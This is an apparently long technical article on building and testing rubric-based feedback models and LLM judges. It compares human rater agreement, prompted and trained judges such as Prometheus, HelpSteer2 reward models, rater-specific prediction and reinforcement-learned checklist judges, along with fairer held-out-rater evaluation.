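In FLASK, agreement between people had an alpha of 0.363 for insightfulness and 0.089 for readability, which seems to contradict the 92.8% agreement in *JudgeProfile*. The choice of measure can't explain the gap. If each response wins about half the comparisons, alpha is roughly one less than twice the agreement rate, so 92.8% corresponds to an alpha of about 0.86.

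People may disagree because scoring one response is harder than comparing two. Strictness doesn't affect a comparison, because a strict rater can still put two responses in the right order. But the students who read short stories also made comparisons, and their average alpha was only 0.070. In *Diverging Preferences*, agreement was lower for MultiPref's direct comparisons (a weighted kappa of 0.268) than for preferences calculated from HelpSteer2's scores (0.389). This shows that comparisons don't guarantee good agreement, but not that scoring is more reliable, because the two datasets had different prompts and raters.

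Leaving out unclear comparisons greatly affected the model judges' results. When two judges chose different winners, both had a consistent view on only 22% of attribute comparisons. When Cao and colleagues used only one order of presentation, they could not filter out inconsistent answers, and agreement on attributes fell from 85.9% to 69.5%. The original comparison was between filtered attribute judgements and unfiltered overall choices, because the judges made their overall choices in only one order. On pairs that allowed a direct comparison, using one order for both gave 76.5% agreement on attributes and 76.7% on overall choices, so the advantage of attributes disappeared. When the researchers counted "no clear difference" as an answer, the judges agreed less about attributes than about overall choices.

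The human result is probably due to the selection of cases. The researchers picked pairs whose differences were easy to inspect and asked about only two or three attributes of each pair. It takes little judgement to see that a list of exercises is more specific than advice to see a doctor. The filter can't explain the result, because the seven people gave a definite answer to 96.9% of the attribute questions.

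People agreed less about insightfulness. In one case, a user wanted to become a morning person. Response A suggested that the user stop thinking in terms of "morning people" and become someone who gets up at 7:00, while response B offered practical tips. All seven people found B more specific, but they split 4 to 2 in favour of A on insightfulness, with one undecided. All 16 model judges with a consistent view chose A. In another case, a user wanted academic books on Inuit mythology, and one response asked why the user didn't want books by Inuit people. Six of the seven people found that response more insightful, as did all 18 model judges with a consistent view. These cases suggest that models agree about insight more than people do, though two cases are too few to establish a rate.

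Different priorities also can't fully explain the disagreement in the story study. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* attributes this disagreement to students weighting the five aspects differently. That could explain why they chose different winners, but not why they also disagreed about each aspect. Their agreement on single aspects was barely higher than the 52% for overall preference. For six of the seven students, the choice on at least one aspect closely matched the overall choice. The researchers take this as evidence of careful judgement, but it could also be the halo effect, with students deciding which story they liked and then answering the other questions to match.

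The differences between the stories were also small. An earlier study used the same five aspects to rate stories by people and by models of varying quality, including many weak ones. Its averaged ratings had a reliability of 0.60, compared with about 0.27 for averages of five students' judgements in the newer study.

People therefore seem to agree when a quality is easy to describe and one response clearly has more of it, and to disagree when the responses are close or the quality is harder to describe. A feedback model has to score close responses too, so the low figures from FLASK and the story study probably show how hard its task is better than the 92.8% does.

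### Whether higher agreement means better scores

There is little evidence on how much training helps. The students in the story study attended training sessions and saw definitions of the aspects above every pair, but still agreed only slightly more than expected by chance. Agreement on HelpSteer2 rose after its makers clarified the guidelines, but their filtering also raised it. To measure the effect of training or clearer level descriptions, a researcher would have to randomly assign raters to receive them or not, then compare agreement on new responses, which none of these studies did.

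Even if training raises agreement, the scores may not improve. Suppose a readability rubric took off one point for every word of five or more syllables. Raters would agree almost perfectly, but they would penalise a familiar word like "refrigerator" as much as an obscure one like "amylopectin". The checklists in *CheckEval* were far more sensible, but they also made model judges agree with one another much more without always bringing their scores closer to human ratings.

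In the story study, the judge models agreed strongly with each other but not with readers. The judge combined several models, using for each aspect the model and prompt that had best matched human ratings in the earlier study. It chose the reasoning model's story in 59 of 60 pairs, while the students did so in 55% of their votes. All five versions of the judge strongly favored the reasoning model. On the 20 pairs from DeepSeek's models, the students slightly preferred the other model's stories, but the judge chose the reasoning model's story 19 times. The judge gave higher scores to stories with shorter sentences, which may partly explain its choices. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) warns that on contested questions, such as what counts as hate speech, replacing people with models that agree more can hide useful differences of opinion.

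A developer needs to compare scores with something other than agreement between raters to tell whether the scores have improved. For readability, the developer could ask readers comprehension questions about a response and record how long they take to read it. For insightfulness, readers could say whether they already knew the response's main idea, then try to apply the idea to a new case, such as why leftover rice hardens in the fridge. Training has improved the scores if they predict these results better, but if only agreement rises, the raters may just have learned the same habit.

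## Building the feedback model

Once a developer has a rubric and some human ratings, they can build a model to score responses. The simplest way is to give a general-purpose model the rubric and ask it for scores. Other designs need training, and they differ in their training data and outputs.

| Design | Input | Training data | Output | Suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted general model | Prompt, response, rubric, ideally a reference answer | None | Comment and score per aspect | New or changing rubrics |
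| Evaluator trained on written feedback | The same | Responses with comments and scores, often by a stronger model | Comment and score per aspect | Large jobs that need a fixed, open model |
| One number per attribute | Prompt and response | Human scores on fixed attributes | Numbers without comments | Training other models |
| Model fitted to individual raters | A judge's answer probabilities and the rater's identity | Scores labelled by rater | Predicted scores for each rater | A known panel that disagrees |
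| Judge trained by reinforcement learning | Prompt and response | Pairs with a preferred response | Checklist verdicts and a total | Training other models when only preferences exist |

### Prompting a general model

FLASK's judge was a prompted GPT-4. It read the prompt, a reference answer, the response and the level descriptions for the chosen skills, then wrote a rationale before giving each score. To find out which of these mattered, Ye and colleagues removed them one at a time and compared the resulting scores with their human labellers' scores.

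| Version of the judge | Pearson correlation with people |
|---|---|
| Full version | 0.732 |
| No rubric | 0.696 |
| No written rationale | 0.683 |
| One overall score instead of a score per skill | 0.673 |
| No reference answer | 0.566 |

Scoring each skill separately improved agreement with people only slightly. For comparison, Ye and colleagues used the judge's overall score as its score on every skill, so it could never match a person who found a response accurate but dull. Its correlation with people's scores was still within 0.06 of the correlation for separate scores. Much of the agreement between GPT-4 and people must therefore have come from telling good responses from bad ones in general. With GPT-3.5 as the judge, separate scores made almost no difference to the Pearson correlation (0.449 against 0.450), but they raised the rank correlation from 0.360 to 0.424.

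The reference answer mattered most, but these figures combine all twelve skills, and a reference answer is a less reliable guide to insightfulness than to factual accuracy. A developer who scores only insightfulness and readability should test whether including one helps.

The benefit of a detailed rubric also depends on the judge. In *Evaluating the Evaluator*, Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues (2024) gave several models three kinds of prompt. The first asked only for a quality score from 1 to 5, the second added the name of a criterion, and the third added its definition and level descriptions. They used eight datasets with human ratings on 34 criteria, gave the models no reference answers, and averaged 20 scores per item. The table shows how the models' scores correlated with the human ratings.

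| Judge | Generic prompt | Criterion's name | Full rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.414 | 0.468 | 0.469 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.299 | 0.349 | 0.367 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 0.324 | 0.367 | 0.334 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.256 | 0.294 | 0.352 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.261 | 0.259 | 0.311 |

GPT-4 Turbo did almost as well with only the name of the criterion as with the full rubric. The full rubric helped the two smallest models more, and Phi-3 did worse with it. Averaged over the judges, the full rubric helped most on two collections of short stories, where the correlations rose from 0.262 to 0.318 and from 0.273 to 0.340. On FLASK's data it made no difference.

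This is probably because many level descriptions only restate how a strong model already interprets the word. Telling it that a readable response is clear and well organised won't change its scores much. A rubric that defines insight by what an encyclopedia leaves out departs from the usual meaning, so it gives the judge more new information. All of these models are now old, and a current one may follow an unusual rubric more closely. A developer can check whether the rubric affects the scores by scoring the same fifty responses with the full rubric and with only the aspect's name. If the scores barely change, the judge is probably relying on its own interpretation of the aspect.

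That idea may be partly a preference for familiar prose. Murugadoss and colleagues also measured how predictable each text was to the models, without asking for a score. On criteria about the writing itself, such as fluency, predictability correlated with human ratings at 0.51, compared with 0.44 for the models' prompted scores. Predictable text is often easy to read, but a judge that relied on predictability would mark down fresh phrases that readers enjoy.

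### Training on written feedback

A company can change or withdraw its model at any time, and the scores may then shift for reasons unrelated to the responses. Cost was another problem in 2023, when scoring a thousand items for several models with GPT-4 could cost more than $2,000. Kim and colleagues trained Prometheus as an open alternative that could apply whatever rubric a user supplied. For that it needed examples of many rubrics in use, and the researchers had GPT-4 write most of them:

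1. The researchers wrote 50 rubrics, each with a description of one aspect and of every score from 1 to 5.
2. GPT-4 read four of these at a time and wrote new ones, then paraphrased them, until there were 1,000.
3. GPT-4 wrote 20 user prompts to suit each rubric. A rubric about whether a message is formal enough to send to one's boss, for example, needs a prompt that asks for a message.
4. For each prompt, GPT-4 wrote five responses, one meant to earn each score, with feedback to justify the score. It also wrote a second response worth a 5, which became the reference answer.

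The resulting dataset, the Feedback Collection, has 100,000 responses with feedback. Each score appears 20,000 times so that the model does not learn to favour one. Kim and colleagues then trained Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters to read the prompt, response, rubric and reference answer, and to write the feedback and then the score.

In this procedure, GPT-4 writes each response to match a score chosen in advance, so nobody has to rate the responses. The label is correct only if GPT-4 can write a response that deserves the chosen score. If asked for an answer about stale bread that deserves a 2 for insightfulness, it may write something far more obviously dull than a chatbot would write when trying to be helpful. The larger Prometheus model's scores had a correlation of 0.860 with the intended scores on new prompts and rubrics made in the same way, but only about 0.47 with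 GPT-4's scores on real models' responses from three other benchmarks.

Kim and colleagues also reported that Prometheus's scores had a correlation of 0.897 with human scores, slightly higher than GPT-4's 0.882. Both correlations come from only 45 responses, none of them about mathematics or code. The 95% confidence interval around 0.897 is roughly 0.82 to 0.94, so the sample is too small to show that Prometheus matches human scores better than GPT-4 does. In a later test, Prometheus's correlation with FLASK's human scores was 0.449.

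People who compared feedback from Prometheus and GPT-4 preferred Prometheus's 58.6% of the time. They rejected GPT-4's feedback mainly for being general or abstract, and Prometheus's mainly for being too critical. Writing feedback also improved the model's scoring. A 7-billion-parameter version trained to give only scores had a correlation of 0.673 with the intended scores on new rubrics, compared with 0.847 for the version that wrote feedback first.

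A developer who will only ever score a fixed list of aspects, such as insightfulness and readability, may not need a thousand rubrics. Examples of those aspects are probably more useful than examples of hundreds of others. Kim and colleagues trained a comparison model on only FLASK's twelve rubrics. It did much worse than Prometheus on unfamiliar rubrics (0.454 against 0.860), but on FLASK's own test it agreed with GPT-4 more than Prometheus did (0.517 against 0.467). Some of that advantage may come from familiarity with FLASK's data.

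The first Prometheus learned only pointwise scoring. *Prometheus 2* (Kim, Suk and colleagues, 2024) added pairwise comparison by reusing the same data. The five responses to a prompt make ten pairs, and in each pair the response with the higher intended score should win. GPT-4 wrote new feedback for each pair on what the responses had in common and how they differed.

Training one model on both kinds of data worked poorly, so the researchers trained two models and merged them. In the simplest form of merging, each weight in the new model is an average of the corresponding weights in the two old ones:

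θ = αθ₁ + (1 − α)θ₂

Here θ₁ comes from the pointwise model, θ₂ from the pairwise model, and α sets their relative weight. The final models used a variant of this method. For the 7-billion-parameter version, the average correlation with GPT-4's pointwise scores was 0.624 after merging, 0.539 with pointwise training alone and 0.485 with joint training. Merging two pointwise models gave only 0.517, so learning to compare responses seems to have made the model better at scoring them one at a time. The researchers could not explain why merging helped but joint training did not.

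The larger Prometheus 2 had a correlation of 0.555 with FLASK's human scores, compared with 0.573 for Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's strongest model, and 0.679 for GPT-4 Turbo. But on their eight datasets, Murugadoss and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.266 when they gave Prometheus 2 a full rubric, lower than for any general model they tested. They gave it no reference answers, which it had always had in training, and many of their texts were stories or summaries instead of chatbot replies. The Prometheus 2 paper warns that such models lose flexibility and can't be expected to handle a scale from 1 to 10 or a checklist without more training.

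The closest successor is *M-Prometheus* (2025), a set of open multilingual judges with a recipe inspired by Prometheus 2. Its models were trained on text originally written in several languages and outperformed Glider, another open judge. Training on original text matters particularly for readability, because translated examples can teach a judge to accept sentences that no native writer would produce. Other recent open judges are trained with reinforcement learning, which requires different training data.

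### One number per attribute

If the scores are only for training another model, comments may not be worth generating. A feedback model can instead read a response once and return a number for each attribute.

An early form, Fine-Grained RLHF (2023), had people mark the spans of text where a response went wrong and label the type of error. Separate reward models then learned to detect irrelevant or repetitive passages, false statements and missing information. Marking spans shows the model being trained which sentence to fix. This works better for a fault in one place, such as the unexplained "amylopectin", than for insight, which may depend on how several sentences fit together.

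In *HelpSteer*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) scored whole responses on the five attributes later used in HelpSteer2, including helpfulness and verbosity. They worried that a model trained only on preferences would learn to reward length, since longer responses are often more helpful. A model that also has to predict verbosity can learn to distinguish helpfulness from length.

For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues took a language model's internal representation at the end of a response and added a layer that turns it into five numbers, each a weighted sum. Training reduces the average squared error:

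loss = average of (predicted score − human score)²

If people gave a response a 3 for helpfulness and a 4 for coherence, and the model predicted 2.5 and 4.2, the squared errors would be 0.25 and 0.04. This loss is lowest when the model predicts the average human score, so its predictions can't show whether readers disagree.

A model trained on human scores has to match the raters' scale, so its scores have a fixed meaning across prompts. An ordinary reward model is trained on preferences and learns only the difference between two responses to the same prompt. Adding 2 to its scores for every answer about bread would not change those differences, so a 4 for an answer about bread may be no better than a 2 for an answer about tax.

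Wang and colleagues tested their models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts that each come with a better and a worse response. A version built on Llama 3 70B picked the better response 88.8% of the time, compared with 66.1% for the same base model trained on the original HelpSteer. The newer dataset was smaller, with about 21,000 responses instead of 37,000, but each had at least three raters instead of one, and the responses came from stronger models. The result suggests that a small set of careful ratings can work better than a larger, noisier one, but it doesn't show that the coherence scores are accurate, because RewardBench tests only which response is better overall.

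To choose between responses, the researchers combined three of the five scores:

goodness = 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence

These weights were chosen because they best separated the better responses from the worse ones in RewardBench. Complexity and verbosity have a weight of zero. How much each of the other qualities affects the total depends on both its weight and how much its scores vary. In the human ratings, a difference of one standard deviation in correctness changes the total by about 1.0, compared with about 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.3 for coherence. The formula mostly counts one quality twice, because helpfulness and correctness had a correlation of 0.94 in those ratings.

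ArmoRM (2024) also learns to predict a score for each attribute, but a small additional network sets the weight of each score based on the prompt. Correctness can then count most for an arithmetic question and less for a poem request. The 8-billion-parameter version scored 90.8% on RewardBench, slightly more than the far larger Llama model trained on HelpSteer2, though ArmoRM's training data included material generated by GPT-4.

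Neither design can apply a new rubric without retraining. A developer who wanted an insightfulness score from the HelpSteer2 model would have to collect insightfulness ratings and train the model on them.

### Fitting the model to individual raters

All the designs so far give a response one score per aspect, regardless of who reads it. *LLM-Rubric* (Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues, 2025) predicts the score that a particular person would give. Its 24 raters judged conversations in which a chatbot helped someone with Microsoft's cloud software. Each rater answered nine questions, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4. Eight were about qualities such as naturalness, citations and conciseness, and the ninth was about how satisfied the user would be.

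The method has two stages. GPT-3.5 first answers each question in a separate call. The researchers record the probability it assigns to every possible answer, such as 10% for a 1, 20% for a 2, 40% for a 3 and 30% for a 4. A small neural network then converts the probabilities for all nine questions into a prediction for one rater. Leaving out a constant, its first layer computes

z = σ((W + Wᵃ)x)

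where x is the list of probabilities, W is a set of weights shared by all raters, Wᵃ is a correction for rater *a*, and σ is a function that lets the network learn relationships that aren't straight lines. A second layer works the same way, and the last step gives the probability of each answer from that rater. The predicted score is the average of the possible answers, weighted by probability. With the percentages above, it would be 2.9.

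Because the network uses all nine questions together, it can learn that one rater is dissatisfied whenever citations are missing while another cares more about brevity. The shared weights let it learn from all raters, which is necessary because the average rater had scored only 31 conversations.

Hashemi and colleagues trained the network on 741 sets of ratings of artificial conversations. They tested it on 223 real conversations between the chatbot and 13 of the same raters.

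| Prediction of satisfaction in real conversations | Typical error | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5's own score | 0.901 | 0.143 |
| Network without corrections for each rater | 0.601 | 0.198 |
| Full network | 0.422 | 0.350 |

(The typical error is the square root of the average squared error.)

GPT-3.5's own scores had a larger error than the 0.82 that came from predicting the same average score for every conversation. Correcting for individual raters helped more than any other part of the network's design. The question about whether citations were present was also important, since the correlation fell to 0.075 without it.

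The errors and correlations are hard to reconcile, however. In the artificial conversations, predicting the average also gave an error of 0.82, while the network had an error of 0.396 and a correlation of 0.401. If both figures described the same pooled scores, an error below about 0.75 would be impossible with that correlation. The correlations may have been calculated within smaller groups, such as each rater's own scores. In that case, the network would have learned a great deal about how strict each rater is but much less about which conversations that rater liked. The same caution applies to Hashemi and colleagues' claim to explain about three quarters of the variation in satisfaction.

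Another experiment shows that the network could predict satisfaction better if it received more accurate answers to the questions. When it received a rater's actual answers to the other eight questions, its correlation with that rater's satisfaction in real conversations rose to 0.717. Without the corrections for each rater, the correlation was 0.582. The eight aspects therefore captured much of what satisfied people, and raters combined them differently. The main limit was GPT-3.5's ability to answer the questions as a person would. Its answers had almost no correlation with people's on conciseness (0.057) or redundancy (0.030), and a current model would probably give the network better answers.

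This design is useful when a developer knows whose opinions matter, such as a panel of editors. It can predict, for example, that four of them would find a response insightful and three would not. But it has no correction for someone who has never rated anything, so its prediction for a new reader is a guess based on everyone else's ratings.

### Training a judge by reinforcement learning

Many developers have no scores for separate aspects, only records of which of two responses people preferred. Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-ARROW*, use such records to train two models together. One, the generator, reads a prompt and writes a list of checklist items. The other, the judge, reads a single response, gives a reason for each item and marks it 1 if the response satisfies it or 0 if not. The score is the weighted share of items satisfied:

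score = (w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w_K a_K) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_K)

Here *K* is the number of items, *a* is the mark for an item and *w* is its weight. Items that state a hard rule have a weight of 3, and items that state a general principle have a weight of 1.

Suppose the generator writes three items for the question about bread in the fridge. The first answer is the one about amylopectin. The second explains its terms but mentions nothing beyond the fridge.

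| Item | Weight | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains why the fridge makes bread stale faster | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Explains every technical term | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Gives a cause that also explains something the user did not ask about | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The first answer scores (3 + 0 + 1) / 5 and the second scores (3 + 1 + 0) / 5, so both get 0.8. A tie can't train a model to favor either answer. Jiang and colleagues therefore replace each mark with the judge's probability of "true" minus its probability of "false". Suppose these margins are 0.96, −0.40 and 0.70 for the first answer and 0.96, 0.90 and −0.80 for the second. The scores become (2.88 − 0.40 + 0.70) / 5, or 0.64, and (2.88 + 0.90 − 0.80) / 5, or 0.60. The first answer now scores higher because the judge's probabilities were closer to even on its failure to explain its terms than on the second answer's failure.

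It is unclear whether such small differences mean anything. On one benchmark, using the margins gave the right response in 98 of 140 ties, compared with 63 for random numbers. On another, the margins gave the right response in 68 of 115 ties and random numbers in 67. Jiang and colleagues point out that the margins, unlike the random numbers, also preserved most of the choices that were already correct. But a developer could preserve all of those choices by using the margins only to break ties.

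Training begins with a short supervised stage, in which both models copy existing rubrics and verdicts from GPT-5 mini. Reinforcement learning then alternates between them:

1. With the generator fixed, the judge scores both responses in a pair several times. Each run earns a reward if it puts the preferred response on the right side of the other response's average score.
2. With the judge fixed, the generator writes several checklists. A checklist earns a reward if the judge, using it, scores the preferred response higher. The shortest successful checklist can earn a small bonus, which discourages padding.

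Both models started from Qwen3-8B. When prompted to write and apply checklists, Qwen3-8B averaged 57.3 over ten benchmark measures. Supervised training to copy a stronger model raised the average to 69.3, and reinforcement learning raised it to 73.1, so most of the improvement came from the supervised stage. The final average was close to that of the best version of RM-R1, which scored 74.0 and is a judge four times as large, trained to reason at length before choosing. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general model from 2025, did better at 78.5.

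A judge can have a high average on these benchmarks and still be wrong about individual items. Reinforcement learning rewards the judge when the preferred response wins, regardless of its verdicts on the items. If it wrongly marked the first bread answer as explaining all its terms, and people had preferred that answer, the mistake could earn a reward. The preferences also concern the whole response, so a checklist that predicts them may be a poor measure of insight. To use this design for a separate insightfulness score, a developer would need pairs in which people chose the more insightful response. They would also need people's own verdicts on some items to compare with the judge's.

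## Testing the feedback model when people disagree

Developers usually test a feedback model by correlating its scores with the average score from several people. When people disagree, this test makes the model look better than it is. A fair test also measures how well one person's scores correlate with the same average, and checks whether the model's scores change with things that shouldn't matter, such as padding.

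### Why an averaged score flatters the judge

Suppose three people give the bread answer a 3, a 4 and a 5 for readability. A judge that gives it a 4 matches their average, while two of the three people are a point away from that average. Averaging cancels some of each person's inconsistency and personal taste, so the average is steadier than any one person's score. A developer who compares the judge with the average, but compares people with one another, is therefore giving the judge an easier test.

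The size of the advantage depends on how much people disagree. Suppose two raters' scores have an average correlation of *r*, and the judge's scores have an average correlation of *j* with a single rater's. If the raters' quirks are unrelated, the judge's correlation with the average of *k* raters is

*j* × √(*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*))

A judge as good as a person has *j* equal to *r*. If both are 0.36, about the level of human agreement on insightfulness in FLASK, the judge's correlation is 0.48 with the average of three people and 0.55 with the average of nine. If both are 0.09, the level of human agreement on readability, averaging three people raises the judge's correlation by 59%. Averaging has little effect when people nearly agree. The nine annotators in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) had an average correlation of 0.967, so averaging them would raise a judge's correlation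 by less than 2%.

*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna et al., 2026) measured the effect on answers to everyday questions in Indian languages. On one rubric, the judges' average correlation was 0.418 with single raters and 0.519 with the average of three, as the formula predicts. The raters' correlation with one another was 0.474, so the judges agreed with single raters less than the raters agreed with one another. Comparing 0.519 with 0.474 would wrongly suggest that the judges did better than people.

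In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten models rate 501 sentences for sentiment and 521 for toxicity, and compared the scores with averages from 10 and 15 people respectively. On toxicity, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.68 between people and 0.91 to 0.94 between the models and the average. By similar reasoning, a single person compared with the average of the others would reach about 0.80, so averaging explains roughly half of the gap. The models still seem to predict the average better than one person can. That is useful to a developer who wants to please the average reader, though rating a single sentence is much easier than rating a whole response.

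### Comparing the judge with a held-out rater

He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, worked out a fairer test and applied it to three existing datasets from software engineering. In these, people had rated 1,163 summaries of computer code, 400 commit messages (short notes in which programmers explain a change) and the readability of 124 pieces of code. The test has four steps:

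1. Sort the items by consensus. With three raters, consensus is high if all three gave the same score, partial if two did, and low if all differed. Nine raters almost never agree completely, so for readability the researchers counted consensus as high if at least five gave the panel's median score.
2. Hold out one rater, take the median of the others' scores, and measure how well the held-out rater agrees with it. Doing this for every rater gives the *matched baseline*, which the researchers compare with the judge's agreement with the whole panel's median.
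3. Check the result without any medians, by treating the judge as one more rater. The judge's average agreement with single people should be close to people's average agreement with one another.
4. Check whether sorting the items by disagreement has itself given the judge an advantage.

The fourth step is necessary because the raters' own scores decide which items count as contested. Suppose three people give a summary a 1, a 3 and a 5. The people who gave the 1 and the 5 are each three points from the median of the other two scores. The summary is in the low-consensus group because these people disagreed about it, so they are bound to do badly there. The judge's scores don't affect which items are selected, so the judge doesn't have this disadvantage.

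He and colleagues used two controls. With six raters, they used three to sort the items and the other three as the standard, averaging over all 20 ways to divide the panel. They also replaced the judge with a held-out rater and let the remaining raters determine which items were contested. If the held-out rater also seems to beat the panel, the judge's lead comes from how the items were selected.

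These checks removed most of the judges' apparent leads. GPT-4 had an alpha of 0.63 with the panel's median when rating how well contested commit messages explained the reason for a change, compared with 0.40 between people. Its lead over the matched baseline of 0.57 was not statistically significant, and shrank to 0.03 with split panels. On contested code summaries, GPT-4 Turbo beat the matched baseline by 0.43 at judging whether the summary covered the important content. But when a person took the judge's place, the person led by 0.48 on summaries of Java code and 0.39 on Python, compared with 0.26 and 0.30 for GPT-4 Turbo in the same test.

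Over all items, the best judge from each original study fell below the matched baseline in all nine comparisons, by between 0.03 and 0.30.

*Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) uses a simpler test, on 103 criteria for marking students' answers. The researchers replaced each human rater in turn with a model and measured how the group's alpha changed. On some criteria it rose, which means that the model agreed with the other raters more than the person it replaced did. This may only show that the person was unusual.

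### Human-Ceiling Agreement

A developer with ten judges to compare may want one number for each. He and colleagues propose *Human-Ceiling Agreement*, or HCA, which is 0 for a judge that scores at random and 1 for a judge as close to people as they are to one another. It uses three average distances for each item:

- *C* is the distance between two people's scores.
- *D* is the distance between the judge's score and a person's.
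- *R* is the distance between a random score and a person's, where the random scorer uses each score as often as people do overall.

Each item has a weight *w*, equal to *R* − *C*, or zero if that is negative. Then

HCA = sum of *w*(*R* − *D*) / sum of *w*(*R* − *C*)

He and colleagues give an example with three items, in a dataset where people use all five scores equally often:

| People's scores | *C* | *R* | Weight | Judge's score | *D* |
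|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 4 | 1.00 |
| 4, 4, 3 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 4 | 0.33 |
| 1, 3, 5 | 2.67 | 1.73 | 0 | Any | Not used |

The judge's HCA is (2 × 1 + 0.67 × 1) / (2 × 2 + 0.67 × 0.67), or 0.60. This means the judge is 60% of the way from random scoring to human agreement.

The third item drops out because people's scores differed more than random scores would. In the real data, this happened to 4% to 34% of items, depending on the criterion. HCA therefore mainly measures how well a judge does on items that people agree about, so it is a poor guide to how a feedback model handles a response that some readers find insightful and others find obvious.

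HCA also doesn't fully solve the problem with averages. On the second item, the judge is closer to the raters (0.33) than they are to one another (0.67), but only because it gave the most common score. A judge that always gave the most common score could get an HCA above 1 without understanding the text any better than the raters do.

### Results on code readability

Nine computer science students rated the readability of 124 pieces of Java code from 1 to 5. Alpha between the students was only 0.23. The table compares the best judge from the original study, Mistral Large, with three frontier models from 2026 and two methods that combine several scores from a smaller model, GPT-5.4 mini.

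| Rater | Alpha with the panel's median | HCA |
|---|---|---|
| Human baseline | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Mistral Large | 0.28 | 0.82 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.18 | 0.85 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.19 | 0.88 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.17 | 0.88 |
| CodeVisionary | 0.52 | 1.13 |
| SE-Jury | 0.46 | 1.09 |

Mistral Large's 0.28 is below the matched baseline of 0.40, although 124 items are too few for that gap to be statistically significant. The usual comparison is with the students' 0.23, which makes the model look better. The three frontier models were significantly below the matched baseline, and they brought no consistent gain on the other two datasets either.

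CodeVisionary, in which several agents score the code and then negotiate, and SE-Jury, which combines several ways of judging, did at least as well as a held-out student. It would still be risky to conclude that using several agents makes scores reliable, because both methods did poorly on some qualities of code summaries. SE-Jury's alpha for conciseness was −0.19 for Java and −0.24 for Python, and CodeVisionary's alpha for the fluency of Java summaries was 0.02. The extra agents may also have added little, since GPT-5.4 mini on its own had an HCA of 0.99 for readability.

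Mistral Large is also better than the frontier models in one column and worse in the other. He and colleagues warn against ranking the judges on this dataset. To measure how well a dataset can separate judges, they divide the average weight by the average distance between people. This ratio was between 0.74 and 2.30 for the other criteria but only 0.19 for readability, which means random scores were nearly as close to the students' scores as the students' scores were to one another. Under these conditions, even Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from 2024, got an HCA of 1.01.

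A developer who finds so little agreement should improve the ratings before comparing judges. Clearer level descriptions, more raters or a wider range of responses would each help more than a newer model.

### Objective and subjective rubrics

Mukherjee and colleagues compared five judges with people on 1,182 answers in eight Indian languages, each rated by three people. The same people and judges applied three rubrics. For task quality, they judged whether an answer met requirements that a rater could check. The researchers class the other two rubrics as subjective, including linguistic acceptability, which is the closest of the three to readability. The table gives average correlations between pairs of individual raters, so neither people nor judges gain an advantage from having their scores averaged.

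| Rubric | Two people | Two judges | Judge and person | Judge–person as share of person–person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.474 | 0.530 | 0.418 | 88% |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.357 | 0.356 | 0.207 | 58% |
| Hallucinations | 0.364 | 0.349 | 0.239 | 66% |

On the two subjective rubrics, judges agreed with one another about as well as people did, but they agreed much less with people. The judges therefore shared a standard that differed from the one people shared. A difference in strictness can't explain this, because it doesn't affect correlations. Rescaling the judges' scores to match the spread of the human scores made almost no difference.

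The comparison of objective and subjective rubrics includes only one objective rubric, and the label "subjective" is doubtful for hallucinations. Whether an answer contains invented facts is a question of fact, though raters may find it hard to check. The gap may have as much to do with how easily raters can verify an answer as with subjectivity. It also varied by language, as judges in Bengali agreed with one another much more than with people, but in Telugu hardly more.

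Averaging several judges helped more than the researchers' summary suggests. For linguistic acceptability, their figures imply that one judge's scores have a correlation of about 0.25 with the average of two people's scores. Averaging five judges raises the correlation to about 0.38, and averaging an unlimited number would raise it to an estimated 0.40, slightly below the 0.43 that a held-out person reached. For task quality, the average of just two judges did better than a held-out person. However, it would be fairer to compare an average of several judges with an average of several people.

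### The evidence that judges match people

Other studies find that judges agree with people as much as people agree with one another. The best evidence comes from *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, which compares judges with individual people, so averaging can't explain the result. Thirteen models and three PhD students, who were also the researchers, labelled 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies by answering yes-or-no questions, such as whether a text was about taxes. In the seven studies where the students agreed most, alpha averaged 0.61 between students, and 0.47 to 0.64 between the students and each model except the oldest. In the other seven, it averaged 0.28 between students, and 0.29 to 0.44 between the students and the same models.

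The models also did worse on texts that people disagreed about. The researchers held out one student at a time and called a text clear if the other two agreed about it. In the studies with higher agreement, the models matched the held-out student on 89% of clear texts but only 66% of the rest. The held-out student's judgment didn't affect which texts counted as clear, which avoids the selection problem described above. Student carelessness can't fully explain the pattern, because the models also disagreed more with one another on the texts that divided the students. On a scale from 0 (all models agree) to 0.5 (an even split), their disagreement rose from 0.075 to 0.250.

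When people disagree about a text and a judge disagrees with one of them, neither has clearly made a mistake, because the text or the instructions may be ambiguous. In one study, clearer and longer instructions raised agreement between students (alpha) from 0.27 to 0.64, and several recent models reached 0.54 or more. Two small models did worse with these instructions.

These results may not carry over to scores for insightfulness or readability. The students had no training and did not discuss practice cases, so trained raters would be harder to match. Most of the questions were about what a text discussed, and a yes/no label leaves no room for differences in strictness. On whether a text used emotive rhetoric, one of the less factual questions, the students agreed no better than chance. In He and colleagues' data, the three frontier models' alphas were only 0.20 to 0.40 on code summaries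 to which all three raters had given the same fluency score. Restricted range may partly explain this, if most of the unanimous scores were 5s.

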